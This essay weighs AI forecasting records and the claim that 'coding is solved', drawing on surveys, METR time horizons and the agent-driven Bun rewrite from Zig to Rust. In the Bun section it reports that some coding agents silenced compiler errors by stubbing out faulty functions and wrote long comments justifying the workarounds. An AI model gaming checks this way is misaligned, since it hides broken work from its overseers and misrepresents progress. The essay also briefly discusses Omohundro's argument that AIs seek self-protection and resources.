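Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated progress, which is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already passed an early warning threshold. Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future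 models.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, by contrast found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the lab's own AI research and development, although AI had automated some parts of it. AI was writing more than 75 percent of the lab's production code by then, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to The News International.

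The two companies may really differ, or they may be measuring different things. Automating most of the coding does not double the pace of research if researchers spend their time waiting for experiments, just as a faster 4GL did little to speed up a project that was mostly maintenance.

Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster launches. The News International describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. That is much weaker than Good's idea of a machine that designs the next one itself, and it is compatible with the October report. Google released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks, and AI could have helped to release them faster without making each one a larger advance. The report is better evidence on pace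 because it addressed pace directly, but it is older than the interview.

If progress continues at twice its earlier rate, the four years to 2030 will bring as much as eight years at that earlier rate, and more if the acceleration compounds. Without any acceleration, they will bring only four years' worth, and Vinge's forecast could then come true only if much less work remained.

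## What studies of past AI forecasts found

Vinge's forecast may still come true, but before studying its details, a reader might ask how similar forecasts have turned out. This is called taking the outside view, and the past cases treated as similar are the reference class. When Backus's team said FORTRAN would be ready in six months, they were thinking about their own project. Taking the outside view would have meant asking how late other pioneering programs had been.

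How reliable a forecast seems depends on which past forecasts it is compared with. Legg's forecast of human-level AI can be grouped with other forecasts of human-level AI, and all of those whose dates have passed have failed. It can also be grouped with extrapolations of hardware prices, and Moravec's were good. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, 2014) cite evidence that the outside view, which judges a forecast by how similar cases turned out, improves accuracy in some fields, but they add that people who use it rarely justify their choice of cases.

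### Turning old forecasts into data

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 included a timeline for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year so that he could compare them. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the 50 percent year if a forecaster gave one. This discards a lot of information. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 would become 2017. According to Muehlhauser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years", which the rule would turn into 2229.

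AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, later interpreted the statements differently. For each one, it looked for the first year by which the speaker seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. Armstrong's method could assign "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" dates 50 years apart, although speakers probably meant much the same thing by both. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median date of 2030 under Armstrong's method and 2037 under the new one.

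The choice of forecasts probably matters more than the method of dating them, and a collection like this can mislead in several ways.

- **Bold statements survive.** People with exciting views are more likely to publish them, and others are more likely to quote them. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates, often by around a decade, and the rest roughly agreed with the statements.
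- **The same people recur.** After removing duplicates, repeat forecasts by one person within ten years and some other unsuitable entries, and adding a few missing ones, AI Impacts had 65 forecasts instead of 95.
- **Undated claims drop out.** In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. A table of dates has no place for this.

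Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 remaining forecasts came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by futurists who mostly knew each other from mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most of these interviews were published on a website created by the Singularity Institute, whose co-founder Yudkowsky was one of the futurists. A search by people with different contacts might have produced quite different results. The 18 futurists had also been arguing with each other for years, so their forecasts provide much less evidence than 18 independent ones would.

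### Always twenty years away

People have long joked that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. That is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can prove the forecast wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the joke, since 34 of the 95 forecasts they examined, about a third, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead.

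They also found a similar pattern among 15 forecasts that had already failed. This comparison is weaker than it looks because only forecasts whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed, which excluded most long-range ones. The other forecasts do cluster, but the data don't show why. Some people may have picked a convenient number, while others may have had reasons to expect AI in about twenty years.

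Another theory, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The theory also implies that older people should give nearer dates, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years until AI.

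### The mislabelled column

Armstrong and Sotala also compared experts' forecasts with those of non-experts, but the comparison was based on a mistake. They concluded that the two groups' forecasts looked just alike, which seemed to show that knowing about AI didn't help people predict it.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that the published data had no column for expertise. The 62 supposed experts were the entries marked "expert authority", one of eight labels for how the forecaster arrived at a date. The label covered both experts who gave an opinion without reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts told them. An AI researcher who calculated a date from hardware prices was counted among the 33 "non-experts".

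Kurzweil, Good, Moravec, Schmidhuber and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were in both groups. Brad Darrach, a magazine journalist, counted as an expert, but Goertzel did not. Sotala (2016) attributed the error to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data, and noted that Grace could find it because he and Armstrong had published their spreadsheet. By then the claim had gone uncorrected for four years, and the 2014 paper had repeated it.

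Armstrong then re-sorted the forecasts by the forecaster's field. AGI researchers work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. The last column gives AI Impacts' median dates for forecasts made since 2000.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54 percent | 8 percent | 2033 |
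| Other AI researchers | 27 percent | 23 percent | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47 percent | 20 percent | 2030 |
| Others | 13 percent | 50 percent | 2101 |
| All | 36 percent | 22 percent | 2042 |

The groups are small, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000, but their forecasts differ. AGI researchers' median date for human-level AI was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers. Either AGI researchers knew something their colleagues didn't, or people who already expected AI soon were more likely to work on AGI. AI Impacts favoured the second explanation in its 2015 *Accuracy of AI Predictions* and guessed that this effect made dates from such groups about two decades too early. It is too soon to score these medians, but in late 2026 the AGI researchers' 2033 looks more plausible than the 2101 of the "others" group.

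### Five famous predictions

The 2014 paper examined five well-known predictions in detail. The first was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers thought that ten men could make a "significant advance" in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. They were badly wrong, but Armstrong and colleagues thought a careful reader in 1955 would have had good reason to believe them, because the organisers included Shannon and the designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer and had divided the problem into sensible parts.

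Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy in a report for the RAND Corporation. He predicted that the field's optimism would fade and that computers would have trouble with ambiguity and context. He was largely right, though he also thought digital computers might be near their limits. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics but was impressed when he read the report.

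Armstrong and colleagues picked these two cases knowing how they had turned out, and they warned that most predictions by outsiders are wrong. It would therefore be risky to conclude from the cases that outsiders predict AI better than experts.

Nine volunteers judged 172 statements about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book, taking them in random order. They rated 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false, and couldn't classify the rest. In his own reviews, Kurzweil had counted 102 of 108 predictions correct, and later 127 of 147. The volunteers' 42 percent is respectable if the predictions were specific and surprising in 1999, which is hard to judge afterwards.

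The last two predictions had no dates. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could behave exactly like a person without understanding anything. Armstrong and colleagues took his argument to predict that AI built on symbols with labels like "red" and "block" would fail, and they judged that prediction correct. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that an AI with almost any goal would try to protect itself and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues agreed that this could happen but thought Omohundro needed further assumptions to show it was likely.

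Armstrong and colleagues' main advice was to be less certain and to trust explicit models more than opinion alone. They also distinguished "grind", steady work whose progress people can extrapolate, from "insight", which depends on ideas nobody has had yet. As an example of insight, they gave the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and asked how anyone could predict when mathematicians would solve it. Forecasters who relied on hardware prices assumed that AI needs only grind, and they seldom defended this assumption.

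### What Simon and Minsky said

Muehlhauser dated the peak of hype about human-level AI to between 1956 and 1973. A second boom in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. The collection has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all based on extrapolating computing power. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn that expectations were too high. This history doesn't support the common claim that every AI boom came with a promise of human-level AI.

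Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote it as a prediction that human workers would be obsolete by 1980, but Simon expected comparative advantage to keep them employed. His next sentence listed work that would suit people, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, but the forecast was still badly wrong about what machines could do. Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years was also badly wrong, since IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the champion until forty years later.

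The quotation from Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, is much less reliable. In 1970 Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky wrote a rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". He had an obvious reason to deny it, but Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, also said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also made basic errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot that could barely get down a corridor could explore the moon for months.

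Minsky was nevertheless optimistic. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". This quotation is better evidence of his optimism because he published it himself.

Other people at the time were unconvinced. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more hopeful about computers. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

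### A poll from 1972

Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of those who answered the question about human-level AI, 27 percent expected it within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years.

Michie said little about how the poll was done, and respondents could choose from only a few answers, so someone who thought 35 years might have picked 50. But *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) reports that the poll had 63 usable responses, while the Singularity Institute's collection had only 11 other forecasts from before 1980. The median answer was 50 years, longer than in almost all later surveys, where it was usually 30 to 40.

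Nearly three-fifths of the respondents to the 1972 poll had proved too optimistic by the end of 2022. The largest single group had not, and histories that rely on Simon and Minsky leave out its view. The poll can't show what researchers thought in 1960, because by 1972 they had already had time to be disappointed.

### Forecasts that were too late

In 2016 Grace surveyed 352 AI researchers about when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found no consistent bias. The researchers had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six.

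Grace asked the same questions again in summer 2022. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived later. This comparison is a little unfair, because the earliest median was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander graded them. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of arriving so early. If their probabilities had been sound, about three of the 32 milestones at most should have arrived that early.

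At least three of the milestones had been reached before the survey began. The researchers expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, although a program had done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five more milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, whatever the current year was. The median change in their dates between the two surveys was three years. The dates would have moved six years later if respondents had done only this, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates. The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 the median date was 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply.

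The two largest changes on the list were in mathematics, where the median dates moved much earlier. The date for proving theorems worthy of a top journal went from 2066 in the first survey to 2037 in the second. The date for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, went from 2051 to 2027.

People with a record of good forecasting made similar mistakes. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, began a contest to predict scores on tests that included MATH, a set of competition problems. The actual scores were far higher than most forecasters expected. Reviews disagree about who did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which gives more detail, says that professional "superforecasters" made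 the largest errors and, unlike machine learning researchers, had not improved by the second year.

A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI's scores on MATH and two other tests, and according to the institute's summary, superforecasters underestimated them more.

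Steinhardt's forecasters predicted test scores a few years ahead, while Simon and Minsky, in the 1960s, predicted general abilities decades ahead, so the errors of one group don't offset those of the other. A person could be too cautious about test scores and too hopeful about general abilities, since a model may pass an exam long before it can do the related job.

### How good the evidence is

The most reliable findings come from questions that researchers set in advance and scored later. Many of the claims people repeat about early AI forecasts have far less evidence to support them.

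| Finding | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 underestimated near-term progress | A survey and two contests with scored questions | Good, but only for a few years ahead |
| People don't date AI just before their own deaths | 55 forecasts, and almost no correlation with age | Fairly good |
| Many researchers in 1972 expected a long wait | One poll with few answer choices | Fairly good |
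| AGI researchers give earlier dates than other AI researchers | 29 forecasts since 2000 | Moderate, and no test of accuracy |
| Forecasters favour dates about 20 years away | 95 forecasts, with repeats and a narrow set of people | Weak |
| AI's founders promised human-level AI within a decade or two | A few quotations, one of them probably invented | Anecdote |
| An outsider can see further than the experts | Dreyfus and the Dartmouth proposal | Anecdote |

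## Whether the earlier failures should discount today's coding forecasts

Forecasts of the end of programming have been too bold since the 1960s, although forecasts of AI's test scores made in 2021 and 2022 were mostly too cautious. By 2026, the forecast that programming would end had returned. Studdert (2026) reports in *What Boris Cherny's "coding is solved" statement means for learners* that Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, announced that "coding is solved" and that he had not written any code by hand that year.

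### The case for a discount

The usual argument is that every wave of tools came with the same promise, ran into the same difficulty and ended with more programmers than before. Four recent writers tell this history, but they don't all draw the same conclusion.

Turkovic goes furthest and sees no reason to think this time is fundamentally different, though he calls language models a real breakthrough. Schwab argues that if the obstacle had been mechanical, such as too much typing or awkward syntax, tools would have removed it by now. He concludes that AI will change how developers work without replacing them.

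*Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* answers "yes and no" to whether this time is different. The machine now writes the code "in a way no 4GL ever managed", but a person still has to decide what the program should do and take responsibility for that decision. The paper acknowledges that this view may be "completely wrong", and advises anyone who meets the forecast again to ask for better odds than "this time for sure". Ng argues only that more people should learn to code when coding gets easier, and doesn't discuss odds.

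None of the four denies that AI can write code. Their doubts are about jobs and about who makes the decisions.

### Putting numbers on the argument

Laplace's rule of succession turns a run of failures into a probability that the next attempt succeeds. After *n* attempts with *s* successes, that probability is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that every success rate was equally likely before the first attempt, and it ignores everything about the attempts except their results.

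Six earlier waves of tools were predicted to leave companies needing few programmers: COBOL, program synthesis from logic, 4GLs, CASE tools, model-driven architecture and low-code platforms. None did this, so language models, the seventh, start with a 1/8 chance of having that effect.

To account for what language models can do, suppose the evidence about today's coding agents is 20 times more likely if the forecast is true than if it is false. A chance of 1/8 means odds of 1 to 7. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 7, a probability of 20/27, or about 74 percent.

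Nobody has measured the 20, and other people would count the waves differently, so these figures only illustrate how the argument works. The table shows how much the answer depends on these choices.

| How to count the past | Chance before the evidence | If the evidence is 5 times likelier | If it is 20 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six failures | 12.5 percent | 42 percent | 74 percent |
| Twelve failures | 7 percent | 28 percent | 61 percent |
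| Six waves, one of them a success | 25 percent | 63 percent | 87 percent |
| Six waves, each half a success | 50 percent | 83 percent | 95 percent |
| Six failures with one shared cause, counted as one | 33 percent | 71 percent | 91 percent |

The number of failures depends on how they are grouped, and counting The Last One and AD/Cycle separately can bring it to twelve. A different reference class can also include successes. "Computer" was once a job title for people who calculated by hand, and electronic computers ended that occupation. That change belongs in a class of jobs whose main task machines came to do, but not in a class of programming tools.

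Counting partial successes changes what the forecast means. COBOL and 4GLs did take over some of the work, so calling each of them half a success is reasonable. But the 95 percent is then the chance that AI will do about as well as they did, which nobody disputes, rather than the chance that companies will need few programmers.

The last row matters most. If all six waves failed because no machine could fill in what a request left out, the sixth failure added little to what people could have learned from the first. A forecaster should then ask whether that obstacle remains. If it does, the seventh wave will fail however good its demonstrations are; otherwise, the earlier failures are weak evidence about what will happen next. Schwab's argument is about the obstacle, so it is stronger than a count of failures, but it also depends more on what language models can now do.

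Laplace's rule also leaves out progress between attempts. By the end of 1996, 39 years had passed without the computer chess champion that Simon forecast in 1957, so the rule gave a 1 in 41 chance of one in 1997, the year Deep Blue won. Anyone who had watched chess programs improve would have put the chance much higher.

Programmers in 1954 had applied much the same discount to compilers, and FORTRAN proved them wrong within three years.

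The second number depends on what counts as evidence. An impressive demonstration is weak evidence, because the failed waves had those too. Rawlings solved Martin's test problem in one statement of NOMAD, and Santa Fe's staff ran a railway on programs they had written themselves. A factor like 20 is justified only if language models produce results that earlier tools could not have produced.

### Longer tasks

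Earlier tools required people to state everything in a new notation, whether COBOL sentences, diagrams or logical formulas. Today's coding agents accept an informal request, write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again. They can also ask about details the request left out, as agents working for simulated freelance clients did.

Researchers also test these agents much more systematically than anyone tested 4GLs. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At the paper's estimated doubling time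 of about 3.6 months, the horizon would become ten times as long every year.

The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks really take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people who tried the hardest tasks were the most skilled, a bias that remains untested.

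Tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results for 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a person needs. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress less impressive, but the gains since models passed the half-hour mark did not benefit from this flat range.

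### The Bun rewrite

The largest public example of agents at work is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner had written it in Zig, a language in which the programmer must specify when to release memory. Forgetting to release it wastes memory, and releasing it twice can crash the program. Bun had many such bugs. Rust, another language, releases most memory automatically, but Sumner thought a rewrite would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, with no time for anything else.

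*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Bun, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and that Sumner had used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for the rewrite.

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. Other copies of Claude worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
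2. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote the Rust, two others looked only for mistakes, and another made the corrections.
3. None of the new code worked at first. The agents went through about 16,000 compiler errors, one part of the program at a time.
4. They then ran Bun's tests and repaired the failures. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

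Rewriting the 535,496-line Zig version in Rust took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at peak, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The Rust version passed the whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks on each operating system, and nobody had removed or skipped a test.

According to Bun, Sumner chose the method, read the agents' output for most of the 11 days, and changed their instructions when they went wrong. Early on, the agents overwrote each other's work. Later, some of them got rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and added long comments to justify such workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

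The tests missed at least 19 errors that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. In one case, a line of Zig checked a result and also carried out a step the program needed. The Rust version looked almost the same, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of the finished product, so the step was left out too. The new version also fixed 128 old bugs.

Tom Lockwood, a developer, was unconvinced. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026), he pointed out that few open-source projects could spend $15,000 a day, and that the price did not seem to include the servers that ran the tests. He also found that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release, and that the number of its bot's proposed changes still awaiting a decision had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. The delay ended when the new version came out in August, but the backlog suggests that agents could propose changes faster than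 the project could deal with them.

By then many people were already using the rewritten Bun without knowing it. Anthropic had put it in Claude Code in June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, blamed the quality of Bun's code. Poor code may explain why Bun had so many bugs to fix, but it hardly affects whether agents could translate the program.

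From start to merge, the agents were about 33 times as fast as Sumner's estimate for people. Counting the whole period up to the August release, about 15 weeks, they were a little over three times as fast. This second figure may understate the gain, because Sumner's estimate of a year might not have included all the work before a release, and rewrites by people often take longer than planned. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives the example of a rewrite estimated at nine months that takes more than two years.

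No single agent needed a three-year time horizon to do this, because Sumner divided the job into files, errors and tests, each small enough for an agent and each with its own check. Deductive synthesis had needed the same kind of help, since two short proofs are far easier to find than one long one. Agents can complete projects far beyond their time horizons if a person divides the work for them and the work divides as neatly as a translation does.

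### Favourable cases

A rewrite is about the best case for a coding agent because the old program already gives an answer for every input. Bun's tests also did not depend on the language it was written in. In another migration at Anthropic, Mike Krieger turned a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend, and that work also ended with a check that the old and new versions matched. Users of Sketch and superoptimizers likewise had a reference to check the results against, which most new software lacks.

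Paul Dix, founder of the database company InfluxData, thinks this objection understates the achievement. In *The end of programming* (2026), he argues that with good direction and a way to verify the results, agents can keep improving a complex program until it works. He expects people to stop writing code by hand and reviewing each other's code, and to look only at the finished product.

Dix's own examples were two new features for InfluxDB, the company's database. He settled the requirements and rough design of each, then left agents to build it. One, which lets other programs read the database's contents in a common format, took 14 hours. The other, which copies data from many small installations to a central one, took 28 hours, and months later the feature was still running in a test system. He had shipped neither and did not consider them ready for customers.

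These are better evidence about new software than Bun is, though they come from an expert who knew what he wanted. Dix's condition about verification also raises the specification problem again, because nobody can write a test for a half-late order without deciding how the program should handle it.

Alex Ewerlöf, an engineer who builds products with language models, takes the opposite view in *Coding is NOT solved* (2026). He grants that AI has made code much cheaper to create, but says that maintenance, reliability and security account for most of the cost of running software. He lists only four kinds of program whose code nobody strictly needs to read: personal tools, prototypes, throwaway scripts and cyberattacks. Most paid programmers work where a mistake can lose money or kill people. He argues that a person has to be accountable there, and that nobody can be accountable for a system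 they don't understand.

The accountability argument is good, but it doesn't require reading every line. Hospital managers are accountable for software they can't read. Osmani used to advise developers to review every line of generated code, but in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) he says that agents can do some of the reviewing, as long as every change gets some review and a person owns the decision to ship it. People would still be responsible for the code, but one person might be responsible for far more of it than before.

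Maintenance is harder to settle because the evidence arrives late. In *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, Nedelcu (2026) points out that the effects of a bad design may take months or years to appear, so nobody has a good way to measure them. A test suite that runs in an hour can't detect them. In *We're all bad at writing software*, Rašić (2026) answers that people write terrible code too, and that good software comes more from thorough testing and sound practice than from brilliance. The fair comparison is with what human teams produce, but nobody can make it yet for programs that agents wrote in 2026 and will still be modifying in 2030.

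### Work that is hard to check

Developers train models by rewarding correct results, which is easiest when a computer can check the results. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress might not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work.

METR's November tests included some tasks that called for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.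 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google had published on how well their models handled tasks inside the companies. He compared these data with the horizons that METR's trend would imply for the same models, at a success rate of 80 percent instead of METR's usual 50. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he calculated an implied horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That puts OpenAI's estimate at about 12 minutes.

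The comparison is rough because Naam inferred METR's horizons from a different index and had little data from Anthropic. But even a tenfold error would leave a large gap, and such a gap fits the results from METR and Epoch AI. Real work includes vague requests and unfamiliar systems, which test designers mostly have to remove so that answers can be checked.

### How much to discount each claim

"Coding is solved" can mean at least three things, and the record bears differently on each.

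**AI writes most code.** This forecast needs almost no discount for the leading AI companies, where it has already come true, as Google DeepMind's figures show. Other industries may lag by some years, and no reliable figure covers all of them. The closest precedent is FORTRAN, which was soon producing most of the machine instructions at the centres that used it. Forecasts that machines would take over turning a person's plan into code have a fairly good record.

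The claim that companies will need few programmers has failed six times and deserves a large discount. Good results on coding tasks would be likely whether or not the number of jobs fell, since the number of jobs also depends on how much more software people buy. The evidence might be only 3 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which would raise its probability from 1/8 to 30 percent. That figure is again an illustration, and the fall in hiring of beginners is a reason to go somewhat higher. The discount should also shrink if agents take over maintenance and testing, which earlier tools left to programmers.

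**In late 2026, AI could not run most software projects alone.** Current evidence shows this without the history of failed predictions. Sumner directed the Bun rewrite, Dix designed his features, and people still guided or contributed to most code changes at Google DeepMind.

The earlier failures are weak evidence about whether AI will eventually take over programming, because none of the systems built then could even attempt it. They are more useful for judging predicted dates, since even Backus's team badly misjudged how long its own compiler would take.

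If the 27-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. If the horizon on real work is 33 times shorter, as Naam's comparison for OpenAI suggests, it will need five more doublings, or another 18 months, which moves the date to the spring of 2030. Naam also thinks the gap is widening, which would delay the date further. A moderate discount therefore seems right for forecasts that name a year before 2030, and a much smaller one for the claim that AI will eventually run such projects.
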